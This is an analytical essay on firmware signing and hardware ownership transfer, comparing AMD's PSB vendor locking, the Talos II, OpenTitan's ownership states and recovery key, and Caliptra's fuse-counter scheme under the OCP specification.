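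The hardware news site ServeTheHome investigated the effect on AMD's EPYC server processors in 2020, when Dell was an early adopter, and found that a processor from a locked system was likely to fail in another maker's machine. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reports that Lenovo also used the feature. One customer bought several ThinkStation P620 workstations and then discovered that their Threadripper Pro processors were locked to Lenovo's systems. Lenovo later extended the practice to desktop machines with Ryzen Pro processors, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB*.

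The owner of a locked processor can therefore sell it only to someone with a compatible board from the same maker, and a buyer who doesn't know its history may find that it doesn't start. ServeTheHome argued that this shortens the hardware's useful life and adds to waste. Dell answered that the feature protects against attackers who plant lasting malware in firmware. Both are probably right. A processor that accepted any new owner's firmware without authorisation would also accept an attacker's, and AMD's fuses have no equivalent of the signed transfer in Palmer and colleagues' scheme.

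Intel's Xeon processors did not have this resale problem at the time, which ServeTheHome attributes to their lack of an equivalent security feature. Where an Intel machine does use Boot Guard, the fuses that Binarly describes are in the chipset, so the lock stays with the board and the processor can be moved to another one.

A buyer can find out whether a machine has the lock. The security firm IOActive (2024) documented a register in AMD processors that shows the state of the fuses, including a number that identifies the system maker. mkopec's *PSB Status* offers a script for compiling a list of boards with the feature on or off. mkopec notes that makers fuse the processors to their own secret keys, which users cannot replace. If the maker stops issuing firmware updates, nobody else can supply a version that the processor will accept. A buyer that wants to resell its processors or run its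 own board firmware would have to ask the maker before delivery to leave the feature off.

### Replacing the firmware on an OpenPOWER machine

Among server processors of this kind, owners have the most control on some machines built around IBM's POWER9, such as the Talos II from Raptor Computing Systems. These machines follow the designs of OpenPOWER, an industry group that shares technology for IBM's Power processors. The owner can replace the board firmware, and the hash that anchors secure boot is stored in rewritable memory instead of fuses.

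The firmware comes in a container that carries three public "hardware keys". According to the signing tool's instructions in Raptor Computing Systems' repository, the processor module stores a single 64-byte hash of all three, which the machine uses to check the keys at boot. The hardware keys sign one header of the container, and a separate set of software keys signs another. An owner should therefore be able to keep the hardware keys offline and sign routine releases with the software keys. The owner can also check whose keys the machine is set to trust by reading the stored hash from the running operating system with one command.

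*Raptor Talos II (Maximized)*, from the open-source firmware project Heads, explains that the owner can install new firmware through the baseboard management controller without opening the case. The owner can also sign their own build. coreboot's *3rdparty/open-power-signing-utils* signs with test keys by default, but accepts a directory of the builder's own keys. Leaving the default in place would repeat the mistake behind PKfail.

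Enforcing the owner's keys takes more work. Coreboot replaces only part of the Talos II's original firmware, and newer versions of the original turn secure boot on by default, so a signed build may still fail to start. In the forum thread *Secure Mode?*, the user jas described a Talos II Lite that arrived with its "secure mode" jumper, a physical switch on the board, set to disabled. The boot log showed failed signature checks, which jas suspected were due to the jumper, and jas asked whether the jumper was documented. With enforcement off, the owner can run any firmware, but so can an attacker who gets into the management controller. An owner who replaces the stored hash must also prevent others from replacing it, a protection that a fuse does not need.

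Raptor had argued for this trade-off in a Crowd Supply fundraising update for an earlier Talos design. It said that locking the first firmware with a vendor's key takes effective ownership away from the person who has the machine, and makes that one key a common point of failure. The MSI leak is good evidence for the second claim, since four stolen keys undermined more than a hundred products and users could not replace the keys. On a Talos II, a thief with one owner's private keys could sign firmware only for the machines that trusted those keys, and the owner should be able to install a new hash. IBM still designed the processor and the start-up engine that runs before any of the owner's firmware.

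## Ownership transfer in OpenTitan

OpenTitan stores the owner's keys in rewritable memory and changes them only on a signed command. It therefore doesn't tie a chip permanently to one maker, as AMD's fuses do, or leave the owner to guard a rewritable hash, as the Talos II does. The project publishes the whole design of a root of trust, including the code that runs on it. Google explains in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that a company can buy chips made from the design or manufacture its own. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, maintains the project with Google and other partners.

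The chipmaker Nuvoton produces the first version, a separate chip called Earl Grey. Fabrication began in early 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), and by March 2026 the chips were in Chromebooks on sale. Google expected to start using them in its data centres later that year. In July, lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) described Earl Grey as in mass production but still named only Chromebooks as a product using it. Engineers expect to be designing a successor, Earl Grey 2, until mid-2027.

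Another version, Darjeeling, goes inside a larger chip. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. Darjeeling was in use in server chips by August 2026, according to a lowRISC press release carried by WBOC, *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs*. Secure boot in these other versions may differ from Earl Grey's.

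### The vendor's stages and the owner's stages

Four pieces of software start in turn on Earl Grey, as OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* sets out:

| Stage | Who signs it | Who can change it after manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Nobody, since it is part of the silicon | Nobody |
| ROM extension | The vendor | The vendor |
| Bootloader | The owner | The owner |
| Kernel | The owner | The owner |

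The boot ROM does as little as possible because nobody can repair it later. It checks the ROM extension's signature against the vendor's public keys, which are stored in the chip's fuses, and then runs the extension. The chip can hold two copies of the extension. The boot ROM tries the one with the higher security version first and tries the other if the signature is bad. The ROM extension then checks the bootloader against the owner's keys, so the owner decides what runs from the bootloader onward.

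Caliptra requires the vendor and the owner to sign the same firmware, whereas each stage in OpenTitan has only one signer. Google says ownership transfer helps users move away from co-signing, so that they control their own update schedule. This is true of the owner's stages. An owner that finds a vulnerability in its bootloader can sign a fix and install it the same day, but it has to wait for the vendor if the vulnerability is in the ROM extension.

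OpenTitan has a good reason for letting only the vendor sign the ROM extension. If owners could replace it, an owner could install a version that kept accepting their keys after they sold the chip, giving them hidden control over it. With this restriction, a new owner has to trust the vendor but none of the previous owners.

The ROM extension also carries out every change of ownership. Software on the chip writes a signed command to a small memory that survives a reset, then restarts the chip. On the next boot, the extension reads the command, acts on it and writes a reply to the same memory. It has to do this during the boot because it locks the vendor's records and keys before it starts the owner's code. Commands can also arrive through rescue mode, which lets someone load firmware over a serial, USB or SPI (a simple link between chips) connection when the chip will not start normally.

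### Keys and signed commands

An owner configuration is a signed, 2,048-byte record containing the owner's public keys and settings, such as which areas of flash (rewritable storage) the firmware may change and which commands work in rescue mode. The chip adds a seal, a check code computed with its own secret, so that it won't accept a configuration copied from another chip's flash as already installed. The chip normally stores two identical copies of the configuration. During a transfer, the next owner's configuration replaces the second copy.

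OpenTitan's draft of the transfer protocol divides the owner's authority among four kinds of key:

| Key | What it signs | When the owner uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner key | The owner configuration, which lists the other keys | When settings or keys change |
| Unlock key | The command that opens a chip to changes | Once for each chip |
| Activate key | The command that completes a change | Once for each chip |
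| Application keys | The owner's firmware | Once for each release |

This division is useful to a company that takes over, say, 10,000 chips. The company can sign one configuration with the owner key and install it on all of them, unless it chooses to tie the configuration to particular chips. It then needs a separate activation command for each chip. The activate key therefore has to be easy to access, probably on a server, while the more valuable owner key can stay offline. The chip also accepts commands signed with the owner key, which it tries if the check against the unlock or activate key fails, according to OpenTitan's *ownership_key.h*.

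Each unlock or activation command includes the chip's device number and a nonce, a 64-bit random number that the chip generated earlier. The chip generates a new nonce after every successful command, which prevents replays, as in attestation. A dishonest technician who keeps a copy of an unlock command cannot use it again, because its nonce is out of date.

### Five ownership states and four update modes

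At any moment the chip is in one of five states:

- **LockedOwner**: the chip has an owner and is in normal use.
- **UnlockedSelf**: the chip will accept a new configuration from the same owner.
- **UnlockedEndorsed**: the chip will accept a configuration from one new owner, whom the current owner has named.
- **UnlockedAny**: the chip will accept a configuration from anybody.
- **Recovery**: the chip has no valid owner and cannot take a new one without help.

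Anyone who obtains a leaked unlock key could use it to unlock the chip for any new owner. Each configuration therefore sets an update mode, which limits what the key can do.

| Update mode | Can the unlock key open the chip to another owner? | Can it open the chip to changes by the same owner? | Does the chip accept a newer configuration without unlocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes | No |
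| Self | No | Yes | No |
| NewVersion | No | No | Yes |
| SelfVersion | No | Yes | Yes |

In every mode, the same owner's next configuration must be signed with the owner key. A thief who steals only the unlock key of a chip in Self mode therefore could not take ownership of it. The thief could still interrupt the owner's service by unlocking the chip, because the ROM extension withholds the keys for the owner's sealed data (data encrypted so that only this chip can read it) whenever the chip is not in LockedOwner, as OpenTitan's *rom_ext.c* shows.

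NewVersion is the strictest mode, because the unlock key has no effect. To sell a chip in this mode, the owner would presumably first install a newer configuration that switches the mode to Open. Installing it requires the owner key, so whoever guards the company's most valuable key would have to approve the sale.

### Handing a chip from A to B

If company A sells a chip to company B and wants only B to be able to claim it, A uses an endorsed transfer, which takes four reboots. The chip's flash has two halves, and A's firmware is in one of them.

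1. B sends A its public owner key. A's unlock key signs an unlock command containing B's key, the chip's device number and the current nonce. **First reboot.** The ROM extension checks the command, stores a hash of B's key, picks a new nonce and moves the chip to UnlockedEndorsed.
2. A ships the chip to B.
3. B writes its own configuration, signed with its owner key, in place of the second copy of A's. **Second reboot.** If the configuration is valid and comes from the owner that A named, the ROM extension applies B's settings to the spare half of the flash.
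4. B writes its firmware to that half, signed with one of its application keys, and asks the chip to start from there. **Third reboot.** The ROM extension checks B's firmware and runs it.
5. If everything works, B's activate key signs an activation command with the new nonce. **Fourth reboot.** The ROM extension copies B's configuration over A's, makes B's half of the flash the main one and returns the chip to LockedOwner.

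B can make mistakes during the transfer without ruining the chip. If B's firmware has a bad signature at the third reboot, the chip starts A's firmware instead, under A's settings. If B's firmware has a good signature but crashes, the chip should go back to A's half at the next reset, because a temporary start request applies to one boot only. B can then correct its configuration or firmware and try again from step 3.

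A loses control at the fourth reboot. Until then, the ROM extension loads A's application keys and, once B's configuration is valid, B's as well, so it will run firmware from either company, according to OpenTitan's *ownership.c*. A can also return the chip to LockedOwner, with A as its owner, by submitting a cancellation signed with its unlock key, according to *ownership_unlock.c*. A could even sign the cancellation before shipping the chip, because the chip has already generated the new nonce by then, and have its own firmware submit it when B first turns the chip on. B would notice that the transfer had failed, but B should not put anything valuable on the chip until it has activated its ownership.

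After activation, A can no longer cancel the transfer, because the chip is in the wrong state, the nonce has changed, and A's unlock key is no longer in the configuration. A's firmware cannot start either, even if a copy remains. OpenTitan's draft says activation erases the previous owner's half of the flash but marks the option to do so as unimplemented, so A should wipe its secrets before shipping the chip.

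OpenTitan can also record more history than Palmer and colleagues' scheme, which stores one previous owner. OpenTitan's code provides for a hash covering the keys of all previous owners. Those owners can't be identified from the hash alone, but a buyer given a list of their keys could in principle check whether the list is complete.

### Leaving the chip open to anyone

In an unlocked transfer, A sets the mode to UnlockedAny and names no successor. The rest of the procedure is the same, except that anybody can do B's part, so this is trust on first use.

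This kind of unlock suits an owner that doesn't yet know who the buyer is. A company clearing out old servers might unlock the chips and sell them to a dealer, who can pass them on without signing anything. As usual with trust on first use, the risk is theft in transit. A chip endorsed to B would reject a thief's key because the key doesn't match the hash that A's command stored, but an unlocked chip has no such hash. A can still cancel the unlock before the thief activates, but only if it can get the cancellation to a chip it no longer has.

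In the project's tests, the chip rejects a request to move from one unlocked state straight to another, so if A changed its mind about the method, it would have to cancel the first unlocking and sign a new request. For a known buyer, the endorsed transfer is clearly better, since B's only extra work is to send A a public key in advance.

### The vendor's recovery key

OpenTitan's draft says that owners can transfer chips "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer of the chip." The claim about assistance holds for an ordinary sale. The seller and buyer provide all the required signatures, and the vendor doesn't have to approve the buyer, answer a request or know about the transfer.

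At each boot, OpenTitan's ROM extension checks both copies of the owner configuration. If one is damaged, the extension restores it from the other. If both are damaged, the chip has no owner keys with which to check firmware, and the extension moves it to the Recovery state. The chip also enters Recovery if the current configuration fails its check while an owner is updating its own settings. Even the rightful owner cannot then reinstall its configuration until the chip receives an unlock command signed with a recovery key, which the source code describes as belonging to the vendor. Once the chip is unlocked, the owner can claim it again in the usual way.

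This should be rare, because both copies have to fail. The ROM extension also makes the current copy read-only before the owner's firmware starts, so a bug in that firmware shouldn't be able to damage it. The dependence is still serious for a buyer whose vendor might go out of business or be prevented by export controls from helping, because a chip in Recovery could then be unusable.

The published code also gives the recovery key a power that seems to conflict with the promise of no interference. When a chip is in LockedOwner and its update mode is Open, the ROM extension accepts an unlock command signed with either the owner's unlock key or the vendor's recovery key. The vendor can therefore open a working chip to a new owner without the current owner's consent. A developer left a note beside the check to add a way of controlling whether the recovery key works there. The behaviour seems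 deliberate, since OpenTitan's own tests, in *ownership_unlock_unittest.cc*, check that the code accepts both keys.

This effectively lets the vendor override the owner in stages. The vendor would need the chip's device number and current nonce. It would then have to send the signed command to the chip through the owner's software or rescue mode, restart the chip, and install and activate a new configuration. Until activation, the owner's firmware still runs, though without access to its sealed data, and the owner can cancel the process with its unlock key. A vendor in another country could not do all this without help from someone with access to the machine.

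Owners can close this route. In Self, SelfVersion and NewVersion modes, the code rejects any request to open the chip to another owner, whoever signed it. An owner can also remove the unlock command from those that rescue mode accepts. But then an owner that loses its own keys can no longer be helped with the recovery key. A large company with well-protected backups should probably accept that risk and avoid Open mode except when it is about to sell the chip. A small company might prefer to leave the vendor able to unlock it.

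### What the vendor can do with the ROM extension

The update modes protect the owner only as long as the ROM extension enforces them, and the vendor can sign a new extension without the owner's signature. Someone would still have to install a malicious version on the chip, but it could then accept the vendor's firmware as the owner's or ignore the owner configuration altogether.

Early in each boot, the existing extension code calls a function that a particular build can use to install or update ownership settings. The function does nothing in the published version, but a vendor would only have to fill it in to change its customers' settings. The developers describe it as a temporary measure for setting up older chips and intend to remove it or limit it to chips without an owner.

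The vendor can also limit its signature to particular chips by including their device numbers in what it signs. This can keep test versions from running on every chip the vendor has made. The vendor could also sign a special version that runs only on one customer's chips, and checking the general release would not rule this out. The public source code shows how the extension should handle ownership, but the signature doesn't prove that the vendor built the extension from that code.

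Attestation gives the owner some protection. The chip measures the ROM extension, and a different version produces a different certificate, so an owner that checks certificates regularly should notice an unexpected change. A fuse setting can also freeze the section of the extension that derives the chip's identity, but the code that handles ownership commands appears to be in the section that the vendor can still replace.

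"Without interference" therefore fairly describes what the vendor's present code is supposed to do if the owner chooses the right update mode, but it does not describe a limit on the vendor's power. The vendor also holds a repair token for each production chip, and using it erases the owner's flash and opens the chip to debugging, as OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes.

### The older specification and the published code

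An older OpenTitan specification for ownership transfer gives the vendor a different role. Under this specification, a chip is either locked or unlocked. Once it is unlocked, either the previous owner or the vendor can endorse the next owner by signing the next owner's keys. The vendor's endorsement is useful for returns because an owner can unlock a chip and send it back, and the vendor can later endorse whoever buys it without contacting the old owner again.

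The older specification explicitly bars the vendor from unlocking a chip that has an owner, so it is stricter here than the published code. But it also lets the vendor fix one owner when setting up a product model, which gives the vendor more power. The ROM extension then contains the owner's bootloader keys and has no transfer procedure, so the owner could never give a buyer full control of the chip, and would need a new extension signed by the vendor even to replace its own keys.

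| | Older specification | Draft protocol | Published code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership states | Two | Five | Five |
| Who can name the next owner | The current owner or the vendor | The current owner | The current owner, or the vendor with its recovery key |
| Can the vendor unlock a chip that has an owner? | No | Not mentioned | Yes, in Open mode |
| Who can repair a chip with no valid owner | Not covered | The vendor's side | The holder of the vendor's recovery key |

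The draft describes the chips more accurately than the older specification does. Its states, commands and update modes match the code, while the older specification describes a different procedure with different keys. Only the code fully describes the recovery key. Vendors can build their own versions of the ROM extension, so a buyer should ask which version its chips run, which update mode they arrive in and who holds the recovery key. Google's announcement praises ownership transfer but does not mention whether Chromebook buyers can use it, so they should ask that first.

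### Buyers that take the vendor's place

A large enough buyer can avoid much of this dependence by ordering chips with its own keys in place of the vendor's. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes how the factory burns in the keys used to verify the ROM extension, with room for four elliptic-curve keys and four quantum-resistant ones. These keys can belong to an owner that acts as the "effective" vendor. That owner signs both the ROM extension and its own firmware, so no outside company can change the rules of ownership by issuing an update.

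A buyer has to arrange this before manufacture, because the factory locks the list of keys and nobody can add one afterwards. Keys can be revoked in the field, but the ROM extension blocks the owner's firmware from revoking them. Someone who buys a finished chip therefore cannot remove the vendor's keys without the vendor's cooperation.

If a cloud company orders chips with its own keys in place of the vendor's and later sells them second-hand, the new owner can install its own configuration and firmware, but only the cloud company will still be able to sign the ROM extension.

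## Ownership transfer in the Open Compute Project specification and Caliptra

Under the Open Compute Project's Device Ownership Transfer specification, by Hillier and Zhang of Nvidia, an owner releases a device without naming a buyer, and whoever installs a key next becomes its owner. In OpenTitan, an owner can name the buyer who may claim the chip. Caliptra implements the Open Compute Project specification but also requires the vendor's signature on its firmware. An owner that locks its key into a Caliptra chip can therefore veto new firmware but shares control of it with the vendor.

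### Two owner keys and four states

The owner can install two public keys. The device checks firmware against the code authentication key, or code key. It checks commands that change or remove the owner's keys against the locking authorisation key, or locking key. As with OpenTitan's owner key, the private half of the locking key can stay offline. Under the specification, someone who steals only the private half of the code key can sign firmware but cannot release the device to another owner.

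A device is always in one of four states:

| State | Owner keys in the device | What a power cut does | What can change the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised | None | Nothing | Anyone may install a code key, or a locking key alone |
| Volatile | Code key, in temporary memory | Returns the device to Uninitialised | A power cut, or a command that locks the keys in |
| Locked | Both | Nothing | A signature from the locking key, or the vendor override |
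| Disabled | Locking key only | Nothing | A signature from the locking key, or the vendor override |

In the Volatile state, the owner must resend the code key every time the device powers up, usually from the baseboard management controller or a separate root of trust on the board. This makes the device easy to sell, because unplugging it removes the key. But an attacker who sends a key first after power-up shuts out the real owner until the next reset. Hillier and Zhang therefore recommend this state only to owners whose attestation can keep a machine out of service until it shows the right key and firmware.

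The Locked state suits owners that want their keys to survive a power cut, and system makers that ship finished machines to places where someone might tamper with them. The owner can replace the code key without unlocking the device by signing the new key with the locking key. As Hillier and Zhang outline this command, it contains no random number from the device. Unless the vendor added some protection, someone who kept an old copy of the command could therefore replay it and bring back a code key that the owner had retired, perhaps because it had leaked.

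Disabled is for buyers who don't want to sign firmware but don't want anybody else to claim the device. The device runs on the vendor's keys, and nobody can install a code key without a signature from the locking key. Hillier and Zhang advise against it unless the vendor signs all the firmware and configuration and the owner cannot modify either.

To release a locked device, the owner asks it for a challenge, signs the challenge offline with the locking key and sends back the signature. The device erases the locking key and moves the code key to temporary memory, so the next power cut removes that too. When locking the device, the owner chooses what the challenge will be:

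- A random number is safest, but a company retiring 10,000 servers needs 10,000 fresh signatures, each made after the device has produced its number.
- A fixed number unique to each device lets the company prepare its signatures in advance.
- A single fixed value lets one signature open every device locked with the same key.

With fixed challenges, anyone who copies the signature can use it later. If the whole fleet shares a single fixed value, the copy works on every device.

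### Releasing a device to whoever claims it next

Hillier and Zhang consider authorised transfer most troublesome at the start and end of a device's life. A vendor would have to sign each new device over to its first buyer, and a company emptying a data centre would have to find out who would receive each part. They propose instead a neutral state between any two owners, called Uninitialised, in which the device runs on the vendor's keys. The old owner authorises only the device's return to this state, and the new owner starts from there.

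CHIPS Alliance, in an article also titled *Device Ownership Transfer*, argues that reuse of servers depends on this. Refurbished machines pass through dealers, and the article argues that the old and new owners should not need to deal with each other. It also argues that burning owner keys permanently into fuses sends working hardware to landfill. The AMD processors locked to one maker's boards may be useless to a second-hand buyer, which is good evidence that the problem is real. It doesn't show that trust on first use is the only solution, though, since OpenTitan offers both an open release and a transfer to a named buyer.

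The main risk is that someone intercepts a shipment and locks the devices before the buyer does. Hillier and Zhang describe two versions of this attack. In one, the attacker only installs and locks a key, and the devices then reject the buyer's firmware, perhaps permanently. In the other, the attacker also installs firmware, which may stay on the device after the buyer receives it. On a device that checks only the owner's signature, this could be any firmware. On a Caliptra chip, the vendor must also have signed it, so the attacker's best option would probably be a genuine old release with a known flaw.

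Hillier and Zhang argue that attestation and the vendor override reduce these risks enough. They also point out that any part whose fuses the owner can burn has a similar weakness, because a thief could burn the fuses first.

The danger continues after delivery if the buyer leaves devices Uninitialised. A compromised management controller could claim them, and so could a malicious tenant with access to the commands. A buyer should therefore consider installing a locking key even if it doesn't plan to sign firmware.

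An owner can set the lowest firmware security version that the device will run, and Hillier and Zhang want this minimum to return to the vendor's baseline whenever ownership changes. Suppose the vendor's baseline is 5, and owner A raises the minimum to 12 after learning of a serious flaw in version 11. After A sells the device, it will accept version 5 again. The reset lets owner B set its own policy and gives the vendor's repair staff a predictable starting point. It also makes versions 5 to 11 usable until B sets a new minimum, so an interceptor could install a flawed release. Caliptra's version counter is in fuses and cannot go down, so a chip would have to store a resettable minimum somewhere else.

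### Two signatures and two vetoes

Hillier and Zhang's specification does not cover vendor signing. If the vendor signs the firmware, the owner's signature is an additional layer. Caliptra requires the vendor's signature. CHIPS Alliance designed it for processors, graphics chips, network cards and storage drives in data centres, and expects chipmakers to use the Caliptra code unmodified. Version 2.1 keeps the principle that CHIPS Alliance calls "dual signature verification of equal imposition".

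This gives each side a veto over new firmware, so when they disagree, the chip keeps its current firmware. Suppose a locked chip is running version 7, which both sides have signed. The vendor releases version 8 with a tracking function that the owner dislikes, so the owner doesn't sign it and the chip continues to run version 7. The owner then removes some unwanted vendor code from version 7, but the vendor doesn't sign the modified version, so the chip won't run that either.

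The vendor probably cannot withdraw its approval of version 7 remotely. It could normally block old firmware by revoking the key that signed it. But under the procedure in CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*, new firmware burns the revocation fuses when it starts, and the owner would have to sign that firmware first. The vendor can still do a lot of harm by doing nothing, because the owner cannot fix the next flaw without the vendor.

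The owner's veto also depends on whether the chip has a fixed owner key to check the owner's signature against. If no owner key is locked in and the owner's fuses are blank, Caliptra takes the owner key from the firmware package. A vendor could then generate a key pair, present it as the owner's, and supply both the vendor's and the owner's signatures itself. Once an owner key is in use, Caliptra doesn't let an update change it without a restart.

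The Open Compute Project's secure boot requirements call for complete transfer of ownership or control, for example by using the customer's keys to invalidate the supplier's. Caliptra's dual signing does not seem to meet these requirements, because the owner cannot use its keys to invalidate the supplier's.

### A counter made of fuses

Caliptra stores the owner's keys in a record in flash and uses a row of fuses to count how many times the chip has switched between locked and unlocked. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, the documentation for the scheme, assumes that the flash is not secure.

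A second small processor beside Caliptra's core, the Manufacturer Control Unit, manages the record and the fuses. The core does the cryptography:

record key = KDF(device secret, counter)

check code = HMAC(record key, record)

A key derivation function (KDF) derives a new key from a secret and some other input. HMAC computes a check code that only someone with the key can produce. The chip stores this code with the record and, while the chip is locked, recomputes it at each boot. If someone has changed even one bit of the record, the codes won't match.

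The chip is unlocked, either Uninitialised or Volatile, when the count n is even, and Locked or Disabled when n is odd. When n is odd, the chip derives the record key from n to check the record it already has. When n is even, it derives the key from n + 1, so that the next record will be valid after the chip burns one more fuse.

The device secret is different in every chip, so a record copied from another chip fails the check. In Caliptra 2.0 and 2.1, the chipmaker decides how to form this secret. That choice matters to the owner because a vendor that kept a copy of the secret could compute the record key for the current count and forge a valid record containing its own keys. The vendor would not need to burn a fuse or request a challenge from the chip.

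### One chip and two owners

Company A buys a new Caliptra chip and later sells it to company B. The chip starts with a count of 0. K₁ is the key derived from a count of 1, and K₃ is the key derived from a count of 3.

1. A's management controller installs A's two public keys and resets the chip, which is now Volatile.
2. The controller sends a lock command signed with A's locking key. The chip puts both public keys in a record, seals it with K₁ and writes two copies to flash.
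3. The chip resets. Early in the boot, it checks that the new record is valid, burns one fuse and resets again. The count is now 1.
4. The chip derives K₁, verifies the record and loads A's code key. From now on it runs only firmware that A has signed.
5. To sell the chip, A signs an unlock challenge. The chip resets, burns a second fuse and erases the record. The count is now 2, and A's code key disappears at the next power cut.
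6. B installs its own keys and locks the chip. The chip seals B's record with K₃ and burns a third fuse, which brings the count to 3.

Suppose A has kept a copy of its old record and bribes a technician to write it over B's. At the next boot the count is 3, so the chip derives K₃ and uses it to compute the check code. The code on A's record was computed with K₁, so the two codes don't match and the chip rejects the record. The technician can't make A's record valid again, because that would require returning the count to 1, and the fuses that store the count can't be reset.

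The technician has still left the chip without a valid record, so it won't start normally. It enters a recovery mode in which the management controller can supply a backup copy of B's record. The backup must match the current count, so B has to save a new one each time it locks the chip. If every recovery attempt fails, the boot stops with a fatal error, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*.

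Chipmakers can have either the control unit's ROM or its early firmware burn the fuses. The ROM is harder to tamper with, but fixing a mistake in it would require new silicon. Firmware is easier to repair, although the owner has to trust code that can change. Either way, CHIPS Alliance forbids the firmware from burning these fuses during normal operation.

### Running out of fuses

Each lock or unlock uses one fuse, so the reference design's 256 fuses allow 256 changes of state, or 128 complete cycles. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* confirms the size of the array and that the ROM reads it by counting burned bits. The main documentation instead gives 256 changes and about 128 cycles for a "128-bit" array, but by its own rule of one fuse per change, 128 fuses would allow only 128 changes, or 64 cycles.

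Few chips will have 128 owners, but replacing a code key can also use fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* describes a method in which each replacement uses two, because the count has to change and still be odd afterwards. The *Integrator's Guide* recommends at least 64 fuses. An owner that locked a chip with 64 fuses and replaced its code key every month could make 31 replacements, over a little more than two and a half years, before only one fuse remained for the final unlock. With 256 fuses, the owner could continue for more than ten years.

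Once the fuses run out, the chip can only be Volatile or Uninitialised. Because 64 and 256 are even, the last fuse always leaves the chip unlocked. Its owner must then send a code key after every power cut, and someone else could send one first. Someone who intercepted a new chip could presumably use up its fuses by locking and unlocking it repeatedly. A buyer should therefore read the count on delivery and ask the seller to explain a count of 2 on a supposedly new chip. A count of 0 is good evidence that nobody has locked it.

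### Ownership commands inside firmware

Sending separate commands to thousands of chips is slow. *MCU Firmware Format* describes an optional shortcut in which the owner puts up to eight ownership commands in a 128-byte header at the front of a firmware release. The ROM verifies the firmware's signature, carries out the commands and then starts the firmware. The owner can leave the header in place because the ROM skips commands it has already carried out. For example, the header might contain a command to replace a chip's keys only if the count is below 3. A chip whose count is 1 burns two fuses to reach 3, and skips the command at the next boot.

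This shortcut weakens the separation between the two owner keys because the signature on the firmware, rather than the locking key, authorizes the header to unlock a chip or replace both of its keys. Someone who stole the code key could therefore also try to take over ownership, although they would still need any vendor signature that the firmware requires. A chipmaker has to enable the feature both when building the ROM and in its settings. An owner that keeps its locking key offline for safety should ask whether its chips have the feature.

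A power cut can also leave a chip without a valid record. When unlocking through the header, the ROM writes a new record for the next count before burning the fuse. If power fails between the two steps, the chip still has the old count and derives the wrong key for the new record. When replacing a key, the ROM burns the fuses first, so the old record is already useless if power fails before the new one is written. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that software alone cannot close these gaps and suggests keeping backups of both the current and the next record.

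### How the vendor override works

The vendor override returns a locked device to Uninitialised without the owner's permission. The vendor authorises it with a private recovery key, and the device checks the signature against a public key or hash that it received at the factory. CHIPS Alliance calls this the "highest privilege key in the system". The specification and Caliptra's reference design differ on when the device should accept it:

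| | Hillier and Zhang's specification | Caliptra's reference design |
|---|---|---|
| When the device accepts the override | Whenever it is Locked or Disabled | When it is Locked or Disabled and its record is missing or corrupt |
| What the vendor signs | A random number from the device | A random 48-byte number, with two kinds of signature |
| Result | Uninitialised | Uninitialised, with one more fuse burned |
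| Who can rule it out | The owner, if the vendor offers the option | The chipmaker, by leaving the recovery key's fuses blank |

In Caliptra's version, the management controller first sends the vendor's public recovery keys, and the ROM compares their hash with the one in its fuses. The ROM then issues the random number. The reply must contain both an elliptic-curve signature and a quantum-resistant one. If both are valid, the ROM burns a fuse, writes an empty record and restarts. If B had locked the chip at a count of 3, the count would now be 4.

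The requirement that the record be missing or corrupt is a weak safeguard. The record is in flash that CHIPS Alliance doesn't assume to be secure, so anyone who can write to that flash can erase the record and force the chip into recovery. An owner could then restore its backup if it still controlled the management controller. The requirement mainly protects against a vendor that can send commands to the chip but can't write to the flash.

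Some platforms may lack even this protection. A chipmaker can set the ROM to offer its recovery service at every cold boot, whatever the condition of the record. CHIPS Alliance lists an unlocked chip and a wrong vendor key among the errors for the override's challenge, but not an intact record. A chip with both the service and the override enabled might therefore accept an override while working normally.

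The reference documentation also says that the management controller must hold the vendor's private recovery keys and sign the challenge itself. Taken literally, this would be a poor design for a real server, because if the vendor used one recovery key for a whole product line, an intruder who got into a single controller could steal the key to all of it. A vendor could avoid this by keeping the key on its own premises and signing there the challenges that the controller forwards.

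The override destroys the owner's lock and makes every backup of the old record useless, but it doesn't erase the owner's disks or other stored data. Keys that Caliptra derives for later firmware depend on the owner key, so secrets sealed with them should remain unreadable to firmware signed by a different owner. Other data would need its own encryption.

### Whether the owner would notice

After an override, the owner's machine might still boot as usual, with attestation showing the expected owner key. The chip is Uninitialised, so it takes the owner key from the firmware package, and the owner's usual package contains that key.

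For better evidence, the owner can check Caliptra's certificates, which also cover whether the chip had a fixed owner hash to enforce. That status should change after an override if the owner's fuses are blank. Hillier and Zhang recommend that devices include their ownership state and both owner keys in attestation, which would show the change more directly. The specification's information command returns the same details.

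A careful attacker could restore these too. The specification's lock command carries a signature over the owner's keys and the chosen unlock method, but no random number from the device, so someone who had recorded the owner's original command could replay it after the override, perhaps after running other firmware in between. The chip would again be locked to the right owner with the right keys, and only the fuse count would differ, at 3 instead of 1.

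The count is the most reliable evidence of an override because nobody can reduce it. Caliptra's recovery interface reports the count and whether the chip is locked, but only on platforms that enable it. Hillier and Zhang don't include a count in their recommended attestation data. An owner worried about the vendor should ask for a device-signed count in that data and compare it with their own log of locks, unlocks and key changes.

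The count might miss some ownership changes. CHIPS Alliance's command table lists another recovery command, which gives a locked chip a new record after checking the hash of the vendor's public keys. The command burns no fuse, and the table doesn't list a private-key signature for it, though it does for the override. If the sender can choose the keys in the new record, the command could change the owner without changing the count. An owner would then have to notice an unfamiliar key in attestation to detect the change.

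### Lost keys and a vendor's master key

Hillier and Zhang justify the override by pointing to ordinary mistakes, such as losing the locking key. A vendor that had to throw away every returned device it couldn't unlock would pass the cost on to its customers.

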